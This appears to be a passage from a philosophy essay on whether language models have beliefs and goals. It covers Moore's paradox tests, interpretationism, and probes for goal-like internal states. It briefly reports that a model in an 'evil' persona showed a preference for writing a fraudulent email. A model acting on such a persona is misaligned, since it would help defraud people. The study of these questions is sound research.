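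A model can also use the language of belief correctly without grasping what it requires of a speaker. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences like this. Overall, the models judged them more sensible than plain contradictions and less sensible than ordinary sentences, as people do. The models also accepted such a sentence much more readily if the speaker was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. But they seemed to get these answers by recalling Moore's paradox. Some of them named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and their judgements about what a listener should infer did not match their judgements about what a speaker would say.

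This finding is a reason for caution about models' statements about their own beliefs. A chatbot that says it believes something may have learned which sentences are acceptable without learning to report its own state. Kripke's disquotational principle applied to people who assent sincerely and on reflection, and we have no agreed test of sincerity for a model. The finding does less to undermine Smolin and Wilder's conclusion, because they compared a model's statements about patients with its decisions about them and did not rely on its statements about its own beliefs.

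The remaining disagreement is largely about what belief is in general. Interpretationists will say that the most capable models have beliefs about patients and werewolves, because we can predict what the models do by attributing those beliefs to them. People who think beliefs must be inner representations will ask whether the probes have found states that meet all four standards, and the evidence so far is promising but incomplete. People who think only conscious creatures have beliefs will not be persuaded by either kind of evidence. The interpretationist answer is good enough for reporting what a model will say and do, provided that we keep to subjects on which someone has checked that the predictions work.

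### Goals

We know much less about what models want. A decision depends on both beliefs and goals, so we cannot infer either from a single choice. If a model turns down a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1, it may think the chance of winning is less than one third, or it may care more about avoiding losses. Smolin and Wilder dealt with this by telling the model what to aim for. Their results show that capable models can act on a belief to pursue a goal they were given, which is different from having a goal of their own.

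Goldstein thinks this gap also gives us reason to doubt that models have beliefs. In people, a belief leads to action by combining with a desire, such as Jay's wish to avoid Sally. A language model produces a word because that word is likely to come next, and desire does not seem to be involved. Goldstein allows that something like desires might have developed deep inside a model and now affect which words are likely, but says the model's choices would still lack the coherence we expect of rational action.

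There is some evidence that language models have inner states that work like goals. The "rabbit" representation formed before the line of verse, guided its writing, and represented the result it helped bring about. These are the main things we expect of an intention, though this one lasted only a few words. Other researchers found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much it favours a task. In the ordinary assistant, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but in the "evil" persona it was strong for the fraudulent email. This preference seems to belong to the persona, because attributing it to the model would mean that the model both favours and disfavours fraud.

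In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could say that models did no long-term planning. That is no longer a good reason to deny them goals, because people now use models to propose hypotheses, design experiments, and write and run the code, as Filbry and colleagues describe. Someone who watches such a system try one method after another until an experiment works will naturally say that it wants the experiment to work. This attribution helps predict the system's next step. But the user supplied the goal, and we would learn more from what the system does when its instructions leave the choice open.

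We could then test whether the model's preferences were consistent by offering it three options in pairs, as Goldstein suggests. Suppose it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it made these choices in three separate conversations, we would have found a conflict in the model's tendencies, but its preferences within each conversation might not be circular. If it made all three choices in one conversation, with its earlier choices in view and no new information, and did so again when we changed the order and wording, we would have the same reason to call its preferences circular as we had with the man and his three houses.
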